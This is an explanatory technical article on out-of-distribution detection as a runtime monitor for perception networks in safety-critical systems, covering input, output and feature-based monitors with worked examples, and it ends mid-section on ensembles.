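# Out-of-distribution detection as a runtime monitor for neural networks in safety-critical systems

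## What a runtime monitor does

A runtime monitor runs beside a neural network in operation and accepts or rejects its predictions before the rest of the system acts on them. Engineers also call it a supervisor or a safety cage. Much of the research on runtime monitors centres on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which scores how much an input differs from the training data and rejects the network's prediction when the score is too high. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) trace the term "OOD detection" to 2017 and give automated driving as a typical use, where a car that encounters something that was not in its training data should warn the driver and hand over control.

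In *The Fishyscapes Benchmark*, Blum, Sarlin and colleagues (2019) give an example of what goes wrong without a runtime monitor. They showed a street scene containing a tiger to a semantic segmentation network, which assigns a class to every pixel of an image. The network labelled the tiger "person" with high confidence. Such networks usually learn from Cityscapes, a dataset that Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016) recorded from a moving car in 50 cities, most of them German, and described in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*. Its benchmark has 19 classes, including road, car and person, but none for animals. This mistake is relatively mild because a car should stop for both a person and a tiger, but nothing in the network ensures that it will label an unknown object as something a car avoids.

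### Why the network has to pick a class

A classifier passes an image through a series of layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before and applies a simple non-linear function to them. The last layer produces one raw score per class, the logit, and a segmentation network produces a full set of logits for every pixel. A function named softmax then turns the logits z₁ to z_K of the K classes into probabilities:

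p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

Suppose there are only three classes, and a pixel gets the logits 4 for person, 1 for car and 0 for road. The exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, so the probabilities are 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%, and the network predicts "person".

Subtracting 10 from each logit gives −6, −9 and −10 but leaves the probabilities unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. A pixel that resembles none of the three classes, but resembles a person slightly more than a car, can therefore come out as 93.6% person. The probabilities also have to add up to 1 over the known classes, which leaves no share for "none of these". Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* that softmax is a normalisation technique and was not designed to yield meaningful probabilities. Unknown objects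 often produce an uneven spread of probabilities over the classes. Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021) note in *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, a benchmark of unusual objects in road scenes, that networks with a closed set of classes tend to be overconfident on objects they were not trained on.

Adding a class for everything else, the obvious fix, would require training images of everything else. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) treats collecting novel inputs as paradoxical, since an engineer who has collected them will usually want to train on them, and then they are no longer novel. Some methods still train on a sample of outliers. They can work very well, though Yang and colleagues caution that the result depends heavily on how closely the sample resembles the outliers the system later encounters.

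### What counts as out of distribution

An in-distribution input comes from the same distribution as the training data, and an OOD input does not. This definition is hard to apply because nobody can write down the distribution of, for example, street images. In experiments, researchers usually treat the held-out test set as in-distribution and choose a second dataset to treat as OOD.

An input can fall outside the distribution through two kinds of change. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs p(x) changes, but the rule p(y|x) that links an input x to its correct label y stays the same. For example, Cordts and colleagues deliberately recorded no heavy rain or snow for Cityscapes, so a pedestrian in a snowstorm looks unlike anything in the training set, though the correct label is still "person". Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance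 of AI and Autonomous Systems*, list further causes, such as a blurred camera, a network trained by day and used at night, or a car designed for American roads and imported to Britain. In semantic shift, the input shows something from a class the network never learned, like the tiger. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as independent axes, so a tiger in a snowstorm would be far from the training data on both.

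Under covariate shift the network may still give a correct answer, whereas under semantic shift every answer it can give is wrong. Yang and colleagues report that most work on OOD detection therefore targets semantic shift. They say that rejecting inputs for covariate shift alone is controversial, because people normally want a network to cope with changes such as different weather. They make an exception for high-risk uses such as medical imaging, where a very conservative system may be appropriate. The remedy can differ even within one type of shift. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) lists cleaning up an image, discarding it and retraining the network as options.

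The vocabulary in this literature can be confusing. Ferreira and colleagues use "novelty" for objects of a new class and reserve "semantic shift" for unusual members of a known class, such as an overturned truck.

The designers set a third boundary, the operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of conditions under which a system is meant to work, for instance freeways, in daylight, in good weather. They write it down in advance, whereas the training distribution is whatever the cameras happened to record, and the two do not coincide. Hodge and colleagues illustrate the mismatch with a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign lies outside its ODD, while a rare European sign that appears in only a handful of training images lies inside it. The network may also have failed to learn some signs that were in the training images, because the training settings favoured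 the best overall score. Checking the stated conditions, such as location and weather, can help with the Chinese sign but not with the other two cases.

The National Academies ask for one detector that checks whether the system is inside its operational design domain (ODD) and another, attached to each learned component, that detects novel inputs. On an open road, novel objects routinely appear within the ODD. For example, a dog crossing a sunny German street violates no stated condition, but a network trained on Cityscapes has no class for dogs.

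Several related fields also aim to detect unfamiliar inputs. Anomaly detection treats all normal data as one group, without distinguishing between classes; a common example is inspecting parts on an assembly line. Open-set recognition requires a system to classify known classes correctly and detect unknown ones. OOD detection sets the same task for a classifier, and the main difference was in how researchers built their tests: open-set studies split the classes of one dataset into known and unknown, while OOD studies took the unknowns from other datasets. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) found that OOD detection has since absorbed open-set recognition in work with models such as CLIP, which match images to text. The meaning of OOD has also changed for these models. CLIP was trained on so much data that few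 inputs are unlike it, so an input counts as OOD when it belongs to none of the classes the user listed.

### The parts of a monitor

A runtime monitor reads a signal and computes an anomaly score from it, a single number where higher means more suspect. If the score is below a rejection threshold, the monitor lets the network's prediction through. If the score is above the threshold, the monitor rejects the prediction and the system switches to a fallback, such as slowing down, relying on another sensor or handing over to a person.

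The simplest useful score is based on the largest softmax probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). The score is 1 minus that probability, so a higher score means a more suspect input. For the pixel in the example above, it is 1 − 0.936 = 0.064. With a threshold of 0.5, the monitor accepts the pixel as a person. If the pixel belongs to a tiger, the monitor has missed it because the score is too low, even though every part of the monitor is in place.

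Designers can attach the monitor to the network's input, internal layers or output. In *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception*, Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025) review monitors of all three types that leave the network unchanged, so engineers don't have to retrain it or put its certification in question. They judge that input monitors catch obvious anomalies but struggle with subtler ones. Internal-layer monitors have more information but often need a lot of computation, and output monitors are simple but suffer from the overconfidence described above. They conclude that no single monitor covers every risk.

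A monitor that checks only the network's input is easy for a separate team to develop, as Ferreira and colleagues observe, but it gives little basis for predicting where that particular network will fail, because two networks trained on the same images may learn different features.

Ferreira and colleagues also count the reaction as part of the monitor, and criticise most studies for stopping at detection. Who has to react depends on the level of automation. Henriksson (2023), in *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning*, points out that with driver assistance, the driver must take over when a function leaves its operational design domain (ODD), while in a highly automated car the system must do so. An alarm that is only a nuisance in a car with driver assistance may require a highly automated car to perform a manoeuvre.

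### Why testing is not enough

Monitoring is one safety strategy among several. Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues (2019), in *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles*, sort the techniques of machine learning under three headings from safety engineering:

- Inherently safe design covers specification, transparency and formal verification, and aims at a network that engineers can show to be free of dangerous errors.
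- Safety margins come from making the network more robust, so that its performance drops less when it meets fog, a new camera or an unfamiliar city.
- Safe failure accepts that the network will sometimes be wrong, and tries to detect the error in time and keep the vehicle in a safe state.

Runtime monitors belong under safe failure. Mohseni and colleagues thought inherently safe AI was still far off and concentrated on the other two strategies. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021), a later survey by Mohseni and others, keeps much the same division and describes the aim of runtime error detection as preventing "model errors from becoming system failures".

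Inherently safe design is so hard to reach because it requires a specification. Ferreira and colleagues show how engineers can turn the aim that an industrial robot must not hit anyone into a rule a machine can check, by comparing the robot's braking distance with the laser-measured distance to the nearest obstacle. Both are physical quantities. No comparable rule exists for "there is a pedestrian in this image", because nobody could write down a property of the pixels that all pedestrians share, including a person in a raincoat half hidden by a parked van. Developers instead have a set of labelled examples, which is always incomplete.

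Formal verification proves that a program meets its specification, so it cannot prove a network correct without one. The National Academies describe methods that prove something narrower, that a network will give an image the same label if the pixels change by less than a fixed amount, but add that these methods do not scale to large networks. Such a proof also does not show that the label is correct. Verification therefore has to rely on testing, which can only sample the inputs a car will meet.

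A monitor partly avoids the problem of the missing specification, because it compares an input with the network's training data and needs no definition of a pedestrian. But a similar problem arises in estimating how often the monitor itself fails. Engineers can measure this only on novel inputs they already have. The National Academies stress that the estimate holds only if those inputs represent the novel inputs the system will meet later, which no one can check before deployment. Schotschneider and colleagues present monitors as a complement to rigorous testing.

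### Counting hits and false alarms

To measure a monitor, researchers run it on inputs whose status they know and count four outcomes. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| | Monitor rejects | Monitor accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar images | 80 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Familiar images | 50 (false positives) | 950 (true negatives) | 1,000 |

From here on, a positive is a rejection. The true positive rate is the share of cases needing rejection that the monitor rejects, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of all other cases that it rejects, here 50 out of 1,000, or 5%. In this table, those 50 false alarms are rejected familiar images. A study of wrong predictions would put "wrong" and "correct" in the left-hand column instead, and the same monitor could then score better or worse.

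The share of alarms that are false depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are, although neither rate does. If one camera frame in 10,000 is unfamiliar, a million frames include 100 unfamiliar ones. At the rates in the table, the monitor catches 80 of them and raises about 50,000 false alarms.

Both rates depend on the threshold. With a lower threshold, the monitor catches more unfamiliar images but also rejects more familiar ones. To compare scores without choosing a threshold, researchers plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold and take the area under the curve, the AUROC. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen case that should be rejected scores higher than a randomly chosen one that should not. Suppose two unfamiliar images score 0.9 and 0.4, and three familiar ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The unfamiliar image has the higher score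 in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

Many papers use the reverse convention. Yang and colleagues count normal inputs as the positives, so a true positive is a familiar image that the monitor accepts. For the table above, their true positive rate would be 950 out of 1,000, or 95%, and their false positive rate 20 out of 100, or 20%. A popular measure, the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%, is easy to misread because its meaning depends on the convention. For Yang and colleagues, it is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the monitor accepts when it accepts 95% of the familiar ones. Blum and colleagues report a measure of the same name but count anomalies as the positives, so theirs is the share of ordinary pixels that the monitor flags when it catches 95% of the anomalous ones.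 The AUROC is the same under both conventions, provided the authors reverse the direction of the score along with the labels.

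## Monitors that look only at the input

Some runtime monitors do not use the network they guard. They check the camera image or readings from other sensors, so they can reject an input before the network processes it. The simplest compare a few sensor readings with fixed limits. The most complex use a second neural network to estimate how probable each image is, but this approach does far worse than guessing on one well-known test.

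### Checking the operating conditions

Many of the conditions in an operational design domain (ODD) can be measured without the camera. In *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) built a monitor that checks such conditions for a network that detects people on an air taxi's landing pad. They tested it on a small drone with a downward-facing camera, using mannequins instead of people. The drone had to fly 20 to 50 metres above the ground at no more than 10 metres per second, keep its camera within 10 degrees of vertical, and stay inside a geofence, a boundary drawn on a map.

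Each limit is a proxy for something that affects the image. A person covers fewer pixels from higher up, speed causes motion blur, and tilt changes the camera's viewing angle. The geofence keeps the background to a bare airfield, without the trees, cars and houses beyond it. Satellite positioning gives the height above an idealised Earth, so to check the altitude limit, the monitor subtracts the terrain elevation, which it takes from a stored map.

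The team made twelve flights and deliberately broke the limits in several, for example by flying at 80 metres or tilting the camera by 45 degrees. They labelled 587 of the 6,993 images by hand. Across the labelled images, the network's precision (the share of its detections that were correct) was 0.74, and its recall (the share of mannequins it found) was 0.51. For those taken within the limits, precision was 0.96 and recall was 0.87. The rules clearly separated good conditions from bad ones, though some of the violations were gross. The higher figures cover only images that pass the rules, so they leave out any correct detections that the rules discard.

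*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) points out that engineers can verify and certify most monitors of this kind because the monitors check predefined rules. A rule about height involves only one physical quantity and two limits, so an engineer can read the code, test values on either side of each limit, and show that the monitor responds correctly to every possible reading. This proves that the software enforces the limits, but not that the limits are right. Torens and colleagues set theirs from the available training data and engineering judgement.

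The system can deactivate the learned component when a condition no longer holds, as Torens, Schirmer and Durak describe in *Context-Aware Input Selection Using Operational Design Domain*. But it can only react to conditions it measures. It can check the time of day with a clock, but a regional weather report will not reveal a bank of fog on the approach. The drone's intended conditions included daylight and good weather, but none of the four rules covered either. A drone with a smeared lens would satisfy all four rules if it flew at the right height and speed.

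### Measuring simple image properties

The image itself can fill part of this gap. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) treats the distribution of the training inputs as one way to define part of the ODD, and guidance from the European aviation regulator, EASA, calls for monitoring both the range and the distribution of inputs. Torens and colleagues therefore added a second monitor, which computes four numbers between 0 and 1 from each image:

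- Brightness is the average grey value divided by 255, the highest possible value. Very low or high values suggest a badly exposed image.
- Saturation is the average strength of the colours, also divided by 255. Haze lowers it.
- Entropy measures how evenly the pixels are spread over the 256 grey levels and serves as a substitute for contrast. If p_i is the share of pixels at level i, the entropy is H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i. It is 0 for a uniformly grey image and 8 when all levels are equally common, so the monitor divides it by 8.
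- The amount of edges is the share of pixels that differ clearly from their neighbours, according to a standard edge filter.

The engineers compute these properties for every training image and fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve on the range from 0 to 1, to the values of each property. In operation, the monitor rejects images whose values lie in the extreme tails, where the network had little training data.

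If the monitor cuts off 1% in each tail, each property alone rejects 2% of familiar images. The combined monitor also rejects 2% if the same images are extreme in all four properties, but 8% if no image is extreme in more than one. If the properties are statistically independent, it rejects 1 − 0.98⁴, or 7.8%. Every rejected familiar image counts here as a false alarm, whether or not the network would have handled it. The drone's network processed up to 15 images per second. At that speed, a 2% rate means a false alarm about every three seconds on average, and an 8% rate means more than one per second.

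The team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens for the last flight to imitate a sensor fault. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed. The amount of edges never exceeded 0.01 with the tape and never fell below 0.1 in the normal flights used for comparison. Blur mostly affects the relation between neighbouring pixels, which only the edge filter measures. The other three properties do not depend on how the pixels are arranged, so randomly shuffling an image's pixels would not change them.

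A joint measure, the Mahalanobis distance, takes account of how the properties vary together. If x is the list of four values for an image, μ their average over the training images and Σ their covariance matrix, the distance is

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

If a monitor measures only brightness and edges, and their correlation in the training images is 0.9, bright images nearly always have many edges. An image 1.5 standard deviations above average in both then has a distance of about 1.5. A bright, blurred image might be 1.5 standard deviations above average in brightness but 1.5 below average in edges, which gives it a distance of 6.7. The separate checks would not reject it, because neither value is extreme enough. A single threshold on the distance also lets engineers choose the false alarm rate directly, whereas with separate checks it falls somewhere between 2% and 8%.

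All these measures summarise the whole image. Ferreira and colleagues consider such traditional methods good at detecting sensor defects and changes in light or weather, but not new classes of object. For example, a tiger crossing a distant part of the street barely changes the image's average brightness.

### Autoencoders

An autoencoder retains far more of the image than four numbers. It is a neural network in two halves: an encoder compresses the image into a short list of numbers, the code, and a decoder rebuilds the image from it. Engineers train both halves on familiar images only, so that the rebuilt image x̂ comes as close as possible to the original x. The anomaly score is the reconstruction error, for example the average squared difference over all N pixel values:

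error = (1/N) Σ (x_i − x̂_i)²

Because the code is too short to store every detail, the autoencoder has to rely on regularities in the training images, such as a road at the bottom and sky at the top. It should therefore reconstruct images without these regularities poorly.

A variational autoencoder gives the score a meaning in terms of probability. For each image, its encoder produces a distribution q(z|x) over possible codes z instead of a single code. Training maximises

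L(x) = E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

where the average E runs over codes drawn from q(z|x). The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 for two identical distributions and grows as they differ, to keep the codes close to a fixed distribution p(z). L(x) is a lower bound on the log-likelihood log p(x), which measures how probable the model makes the image, so −L(x) can serve as an anomaly score.

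Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2019) used this score in *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors*. They trained a variational autoencoder on roughly 8,000 simulated images of a sunny highway, reduced to 320 × 192 pixels. The unfamiliar inputs were the test images with fog overlaid and 488 images of city streets. The AUROC was 1, the maximum, for both sets, so it did not reflect that the city scenes were the harder case, with scores closer to those of the sunny highway.

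The test was easy because all the images came from one simulator and the fog altered most of each picture. A simple check on saturation or entropy might have caught the fog as well, but the study did not include one. It also had no perception network for the monitor to protect, so it could not show whether the rejections would have prevented any errors. Henriksson later designed the outlier detector for SMIRK, an emergency braking system for pedestrians.

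An autoencoder may rebuild strange images well, because training lowers the error on familiar images but does nothing to raise it on others. Much of what the autoencoder learns, such as how smooth surfaces and straight edges look, applies to almost any photograph. The longer the code, the closer the autoencoder comes to copying its input. Plain images are also easy to rebuild whatever they show, so a blank wall filling the frame may get a lower error than a familiar street lined with leafy trees.

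Averaging the reconstruction error over the whole image can hide small objects. If a tiger covers 1% of the image and its pixels have ten times the usual error, the average rises by only 9%, which may be less than the normal variation between two street images. Ferreira and colleagues still think autoencoders are more likely than traditional methods to detect changes in what an image shows. They also describe a variant that looks for outliers among the autoencoder's codes instead of measuring the reconstruction error.

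### Density models and the likelihood failure

A density model estimates p(x) itself, and a monitor can reject images to which it gives a low likelihood. One type, the normalizing flow, can compute this value exactly. It uses an invertible function f to turn an image x into a point z = f(x), and training shapes f so that these points follow a standard normal distribution. The log-likelihood is then

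log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

where the last term, the volume term, corrects for how much f stretches or shrinks the space around x.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested this idea in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained Glow, a flow model, on CIFAR-10, which contains 32 × 32 pixel photographs of dogs, trucks, horses and the like, then gave it photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. They measured the results in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a more probable image. The CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and the house numbers 2.389. Each image has 3,072 values, so the model assigned the house numbers a log-probability about 3,300 bits higher per image, on average.

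The whole distribution of likelihoods had shifted, so the effect did not come from a few odd images. The same thing happened with a flow trained on faces, with variational autoencoders, and with PixelCNN, which predicts an image pixel by pixel. *WAIC, but Why?* (2018) reported the effect in the same year. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) reports an AUROC below 0.1 for CIFAR-10 against house numbers. Reversing the score would not solve the problem, because a flow trained on house numbers does not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 images.

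Nalisnick and colleagues first suspected the volume term, which raised the likelihood of the house numbers, but a flow with the same volume term for every image failed too. Their analysis suggested that pixel statistics were the cause. House-number images have similar average pixel values to CIFAR-10 images but vary less around them, which places them nearer the centre of the distribution, where the density is high. Training images need not lie in this high-density region. In a standard normal distribution with 3,072 dimensions, for example, the density peaks at the centre, but nearly all samples lie about 55 units away because there is so much more space at that distance.

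A later explanation uses the entropy H of a whole distribution of images, which is high when the images are varied and detailed. Kim and Yoon take it from work by Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem. For training images from a distribution P, strange images from Q and a model p_θ, the average gap in log-likelihood is

E_P[log p_θ(x)] − E_Q[log p_θ(x)] = KL(Q ‖ p_θ) − KL(P ‖ p_θ) + H(Q) − H(P)

The monitor works only if this gap is positive. The first term is large when the model fits the strange images badly, and the second is small when the model is well trained. But if the strange images are much simpler than the training images, H(Q) − H(P) is strongly negative and can make the whole gap negative. This could happen even if the model matched P perfectly.

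House-number images take 2.057 bits per dimension under a Glow model trained on house numbers and 2.389 under one trained on CIFAR-10, so unfamiliarity adds about 0.33 bits. CIFAR-10 images take 3.464 bits even under the model trained on them, 1.41 more than house numbers under theirs. By this rough comparison, the difference in complexity between the two datasets has more than four times the effect of unfamiliarity.

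*OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) also found the failure most pronounced when the training images are the more complex ones. However, *Resultant* (2024) notes that complexity cannot explain failures between datasets of similar complexity, and describes the problem as unresolved. Complexity alone also doesn't explain a result with fog, which should make images simpler by washing out contrast. The autoencoder of Henriksson and colleagues scored foggy images as more suspect, presumably because the poor fit outweighed the simplicity.

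Several repairs try to cancel the advantage of simple images. One compares the likelihood with that from a second, more general model, to remove the effect of whatever makes an image easy for both. Another corrects for how small the image file becomes under a general-purpose compressor such as PNG. *WAIC, but Why?* combines several density models and uses their disagreement as a further sign of unfamiliarity. A typicality test rejects unusually high likelihoods as well as low ones, which can catch the house numbers but misses any strange image with an ordinary likelihood. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) criticises most such repairs for still relying on one or a few numbers derived from the likelihood. Its method judges inputs in batches, whereas a runtime monitor in a car needs a decision on each frame.

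Kim and Yoon add random noise to each image before the flow scores it, with more noise for less familiar images. They measure familiarity using a separate network, pretrained on a large image collection, to extract features from each image. The familiarity λ is the highest cosine similarity between the image's features and those of any stored training image. The noise has standard deviation (1 − λ)α, where α sets the overall strength. Since noise raises entropy, it removes the advantage of simple, unfamiliar images, and the likelihoods came out in the expected order on ten pairs of datasets.

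The method worked about as well when Kim and Yoon gave the flow only the noise, without the image. This suggests that its performance comes mostly from the pretrained features and that the flow does little more than measure the noise. If so, an engineer could use the similarity directly as the score. Researchers have tested features from large pretrained models this way on driving images.

### Independence from the network

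Dario and colleagues would reserve the term "OOD monitor" for monitors that use only the input and data about it. If a monitor uses signals from inside the network, an alarm could come from a strange input or from the network misreading an ordinary one. An input monitor avoids this ambiguity, and a fault in the network's weights cannot corrupt its score. Engineers can also replace the network without rebuilding the monitor, as long as the training data stay the same.

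This independence is less reassuring when the monitor is also a neural network. Henriksson and colleagues describe supervising one deep network with another as a catch-22, though they add that safety engineers often use two independently built components for the same function.

Because an input monitor works independently of the network, it gives a foggy image the same score whether the network handles fog well or fails completely. Ferreira and colleagues therefore recommend input monitors where the ODD is clearly defined and the network is reliably free of errors inside it. The drone's network did not meet the second condition. It still missed 13% of the mannequins within the limits, and no rule about height or speed could catch those misses. Input monitors also commonly reject images that the network handles correctly. When Dario and colleagues applied the four image properties to runway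 images, the monitor rejected about 19% of an ordinary test set, and the network had been right in nearly four out of five of those rejections.

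## Monitors that read the network's outputs and internal features

Monitors that read the network's outputs or hidden layers can respond to how that network processes an image, whereas input monitors cannot. Most monitors of this kind are post-hoc, meaning engineers add them to a trained network without retraining it.

For each image, the network's second-to-last layer outputs a feature vector h of a few hundred or a few thousand numbers. The last layer then computes the logits z = Wh + b, where W is a matrix of learned weights and b is a vector of learned constants. Output monitors read z, and feature monitors read h or the activations of earlier layers.

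Many studies of these monitors report a miss rate, the share of unfamiliar images that the monitor accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

### Maximum softmax probability and ODIN

The simplest score, 1 minus the largest softmax probability, requires fitting only a threshold and adds almost no computation, because the network already produces the probabilities. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) reports an AUROC of 0.95 for distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from photographs of scenes, and 0.93 for distinguishing the network's wrong predictions on CIFAR-10 from its correct ones. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described the score as hard to beat as a general-purpose baseline.

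The score is useful only for ranking inputs. A classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%, but it tended to give real digits higher confidence, so the AUROC was still 0.90. A monitor that rejected only predictions below 50% confidence would have accepted most of that noise. The ranking also gets worse when many inputs score near 100%. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) reports that a digit classifier labelled about 4,000 of 10,000 pictures of clothes as some digit with more than 95% confidence.

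Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, developed a method called ODIN to pull such scores apart. For each image, the monitor takes three steps:

1. It runs the network and computes the largest softmax probability at a temperature T, which is S(x; T) = max_k exp(z_k/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T).
2. It works backwards through the network to find how each pixel affects S, then shifts every pixel by a tiny amount ε in the direction that raises S. The new image is x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ log S(x; T)).
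3. It runs the network again on x̃ and uses 1 − S(x̃; T) as the anomaly score.

The shift tends to raise confidence more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones, which widens the gap between their confidence scores. Typical settings are T = 1000 and ε = 0.0012.

With ordinary softmax (T = 1), the score depends mainly on the gap between the top logit and its closest rival. At a high temperature, it depends on the gap between the top logit and the average of all logits. Suppose one image has the logits (6, 2, −8) and another has (5, 0, 0). Ordinary softmax gives top-class probabilities of 98.2% and 98.7%, so the first image looks slightly more suspect. At T = 1000, the probabilities are 33.53% and 33.44%, so the second looks more suspect. The absolute values are no longer meaningful, but the monitor uses only their order.

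With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, ODIN cut the miss rate from 34.7% to 4.3% on small crops from ImageNet, a large collection of web photographs. With a Wide ResNet, another common design, the miss rate fell only from 38.9% to 23.4%.

These results depended on tuning with unfamiliar images, which an engineer preparing for unknown objects on a road can't do in advance. Liang and colleagues set aside 1,000 images from each unfamiliar dataset to choose T and ε, though they found that the choice of tuning images seemed to matter little. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) objects that this tuning produces a separate ε for every unfamiliar dataset in the benchmark, and instead chooses ε without unfamiliar images.

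*Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (Henriksson, Berger et al., 2022) tested ODIN with only one setting per network. ODIN beat the plain softmax score on downscaled ImageNet photographs for all four networks, but by less than 0.02 in AUROC. On house numbers, it did worse than plain softmax for three of the four.

### The energy score

Softmax discards the overall level of the logits, and neither temperature nor a better threshold can bring it back. Take the logits (6, 1, 0) for one image and (2, −3, −4) for another. Each logit of the second image is 4 lower, so the top softmax probability is 0.991 for both. The logarithm of the sum of the exponentials, or log-sum-exp, does differ:

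log(e⁶ + e¹ + e⁰) = 6.01

log(e² + e⁻³ + e⁻⁴) = 2.01

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, use the negative of this quantity as an anomaly score:

E(x) = −log Σ_k exp(z_k)

The two images have energies of −6.01 and −2.01, so the second is more suspect. The logarithm of the top softmax probability equals z_max + E(x), which is 6 − 6.01 for the first image and 2 − 2.01 for the second. Both come to about −0.01, so softmax confidence doesn't reflect the difference in energy between the images. Liu and colleagues show a real example with a CIFAR-10 image and a photo of a house number. The network's confidence was 1.00 for the CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 for the house number, while their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

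Only the score's threshold has to be fitted, and computing the score at run time adds one short sum. On a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, it lowered the average miss rate over six unfamiliar datasets from 51.0% with plain softmax to 33.0%. The average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and softmax had the higher AUROC on two of the six datasets, textures and house numbers. Much of the score's advantage therefore depends on where the threshold is set.

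Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of familiar images because it raises the logit of the correct class, but the link is indirect. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the usual training loss unchanged, so that loss does not fix the level that the energy score measures. They also fine-tuned the network on a large set of outlier images, with an extra loss that pushes apart the energies of familiar and unfamiliar images. This reduced the average miss rate to 3.3%, though, like all training on outliers, it depends on the sample of outliers used.

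### Confidence far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that in networks built from ReLU units, confidence generally rises as inputs move away from the training data. A ReLU unit outputs max(0, a) for an incoming value a, so it is linear on either side of zero. A network of such units therefore divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

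As an input x is multiplied by a growing factor α, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves, because there are finitely many regions. From then on, each logit changes at a steady rate. For example, if a two-class network's logits are 2α + 1 and α + 3, their difference is α − 2. The two classes are equally likely at α = 2, but confidence in the first class is 95% at α = 5 and 99.995% at α = 12. Confidence approaches 100% as long as no two classes have identical weights in that region, which is a very mild condition.

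Raising the temperature only slows this growth. The energy score also fails in the example, because both logits increase, which makes the input look more and more familiar. In other cases all the logits might fall, and the energy score would then raise an alarm.

The theorem doesn't directly apply to camera images, because pixel values have a maximum and so an image can't be scaled up indefinitely. Hein and colleagues acknowledge this limit, but they still constructed noise images that received high confidence. Their remedy is to train the network to give every class equal probability on noise, including the noise in each neighbourhood that receives the highest confidence. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead adds an extra class whose logit is designed to dominate far from the data. Both remedies change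 the network, so neither is post-hoc.

A related problem occurs on ordinary photographs. Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, found that unfamiliar images often produce a few unusually large values in the feature vector, which inflate the logits. Their method clips each feature at a ceiling c:

h̄_i = min(h_i, c)

To fit the monitor, engineers collect the features of familiar images and set the clipping threshold c so that 90% of the feature values lie below it. At run time, the monitor reduces any feature value above c to c, recomputes the logits and usually calculates the energy score from them.

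Suppose a class's logit is the sum of three features. A familiar image with features (0.9, 0.8, 0.9) has a logit of 2.6, and an unfamiliar one with features (0.5, 0.8, 6.0) has a logit of 7.3, so the unfamiliar image looks like a much stronger match for the class. Capping each feature at 1 lowers the unfamiliar image's logit to 2.3 and leaves the familiar image's at 2.6.

On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, clipping cut the average miss rate of the energy score from 58.4% to 31.4%. On CIFAR-10 it fell only from 35.6% to 32.9%. The miss rate also depends on the ceiling, which Sun and colleagues chose using noise images. When they lowered it to the 65th percentile, the miss rate rose to 74.6%. At the 90th percentile, clipping reduced the network's own accuracy from 75.1% to 73.8%, but a system can avoid this by using the unclipped features for its predictions.

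ReAct relies on unfamiliar images producing a particular activation pattern, which may not occur in every type of network. *CORE* (2026) reports that methods which reshape activations before recomputing the logits fail systematically on two transformer networks trained on ImageNet, ViT and Swin.

### Ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout

A single network can be confident for accidental reasons, such as the random weights it started from. A deep ensemble consists of several networks that engineers train separately for the same task, each from a different random start. At run time, the monitor averages their probabilities into p̄ and can use the entropy of the average as its score:

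H(p̄) = −Σ_k p̄_k log p̄_k

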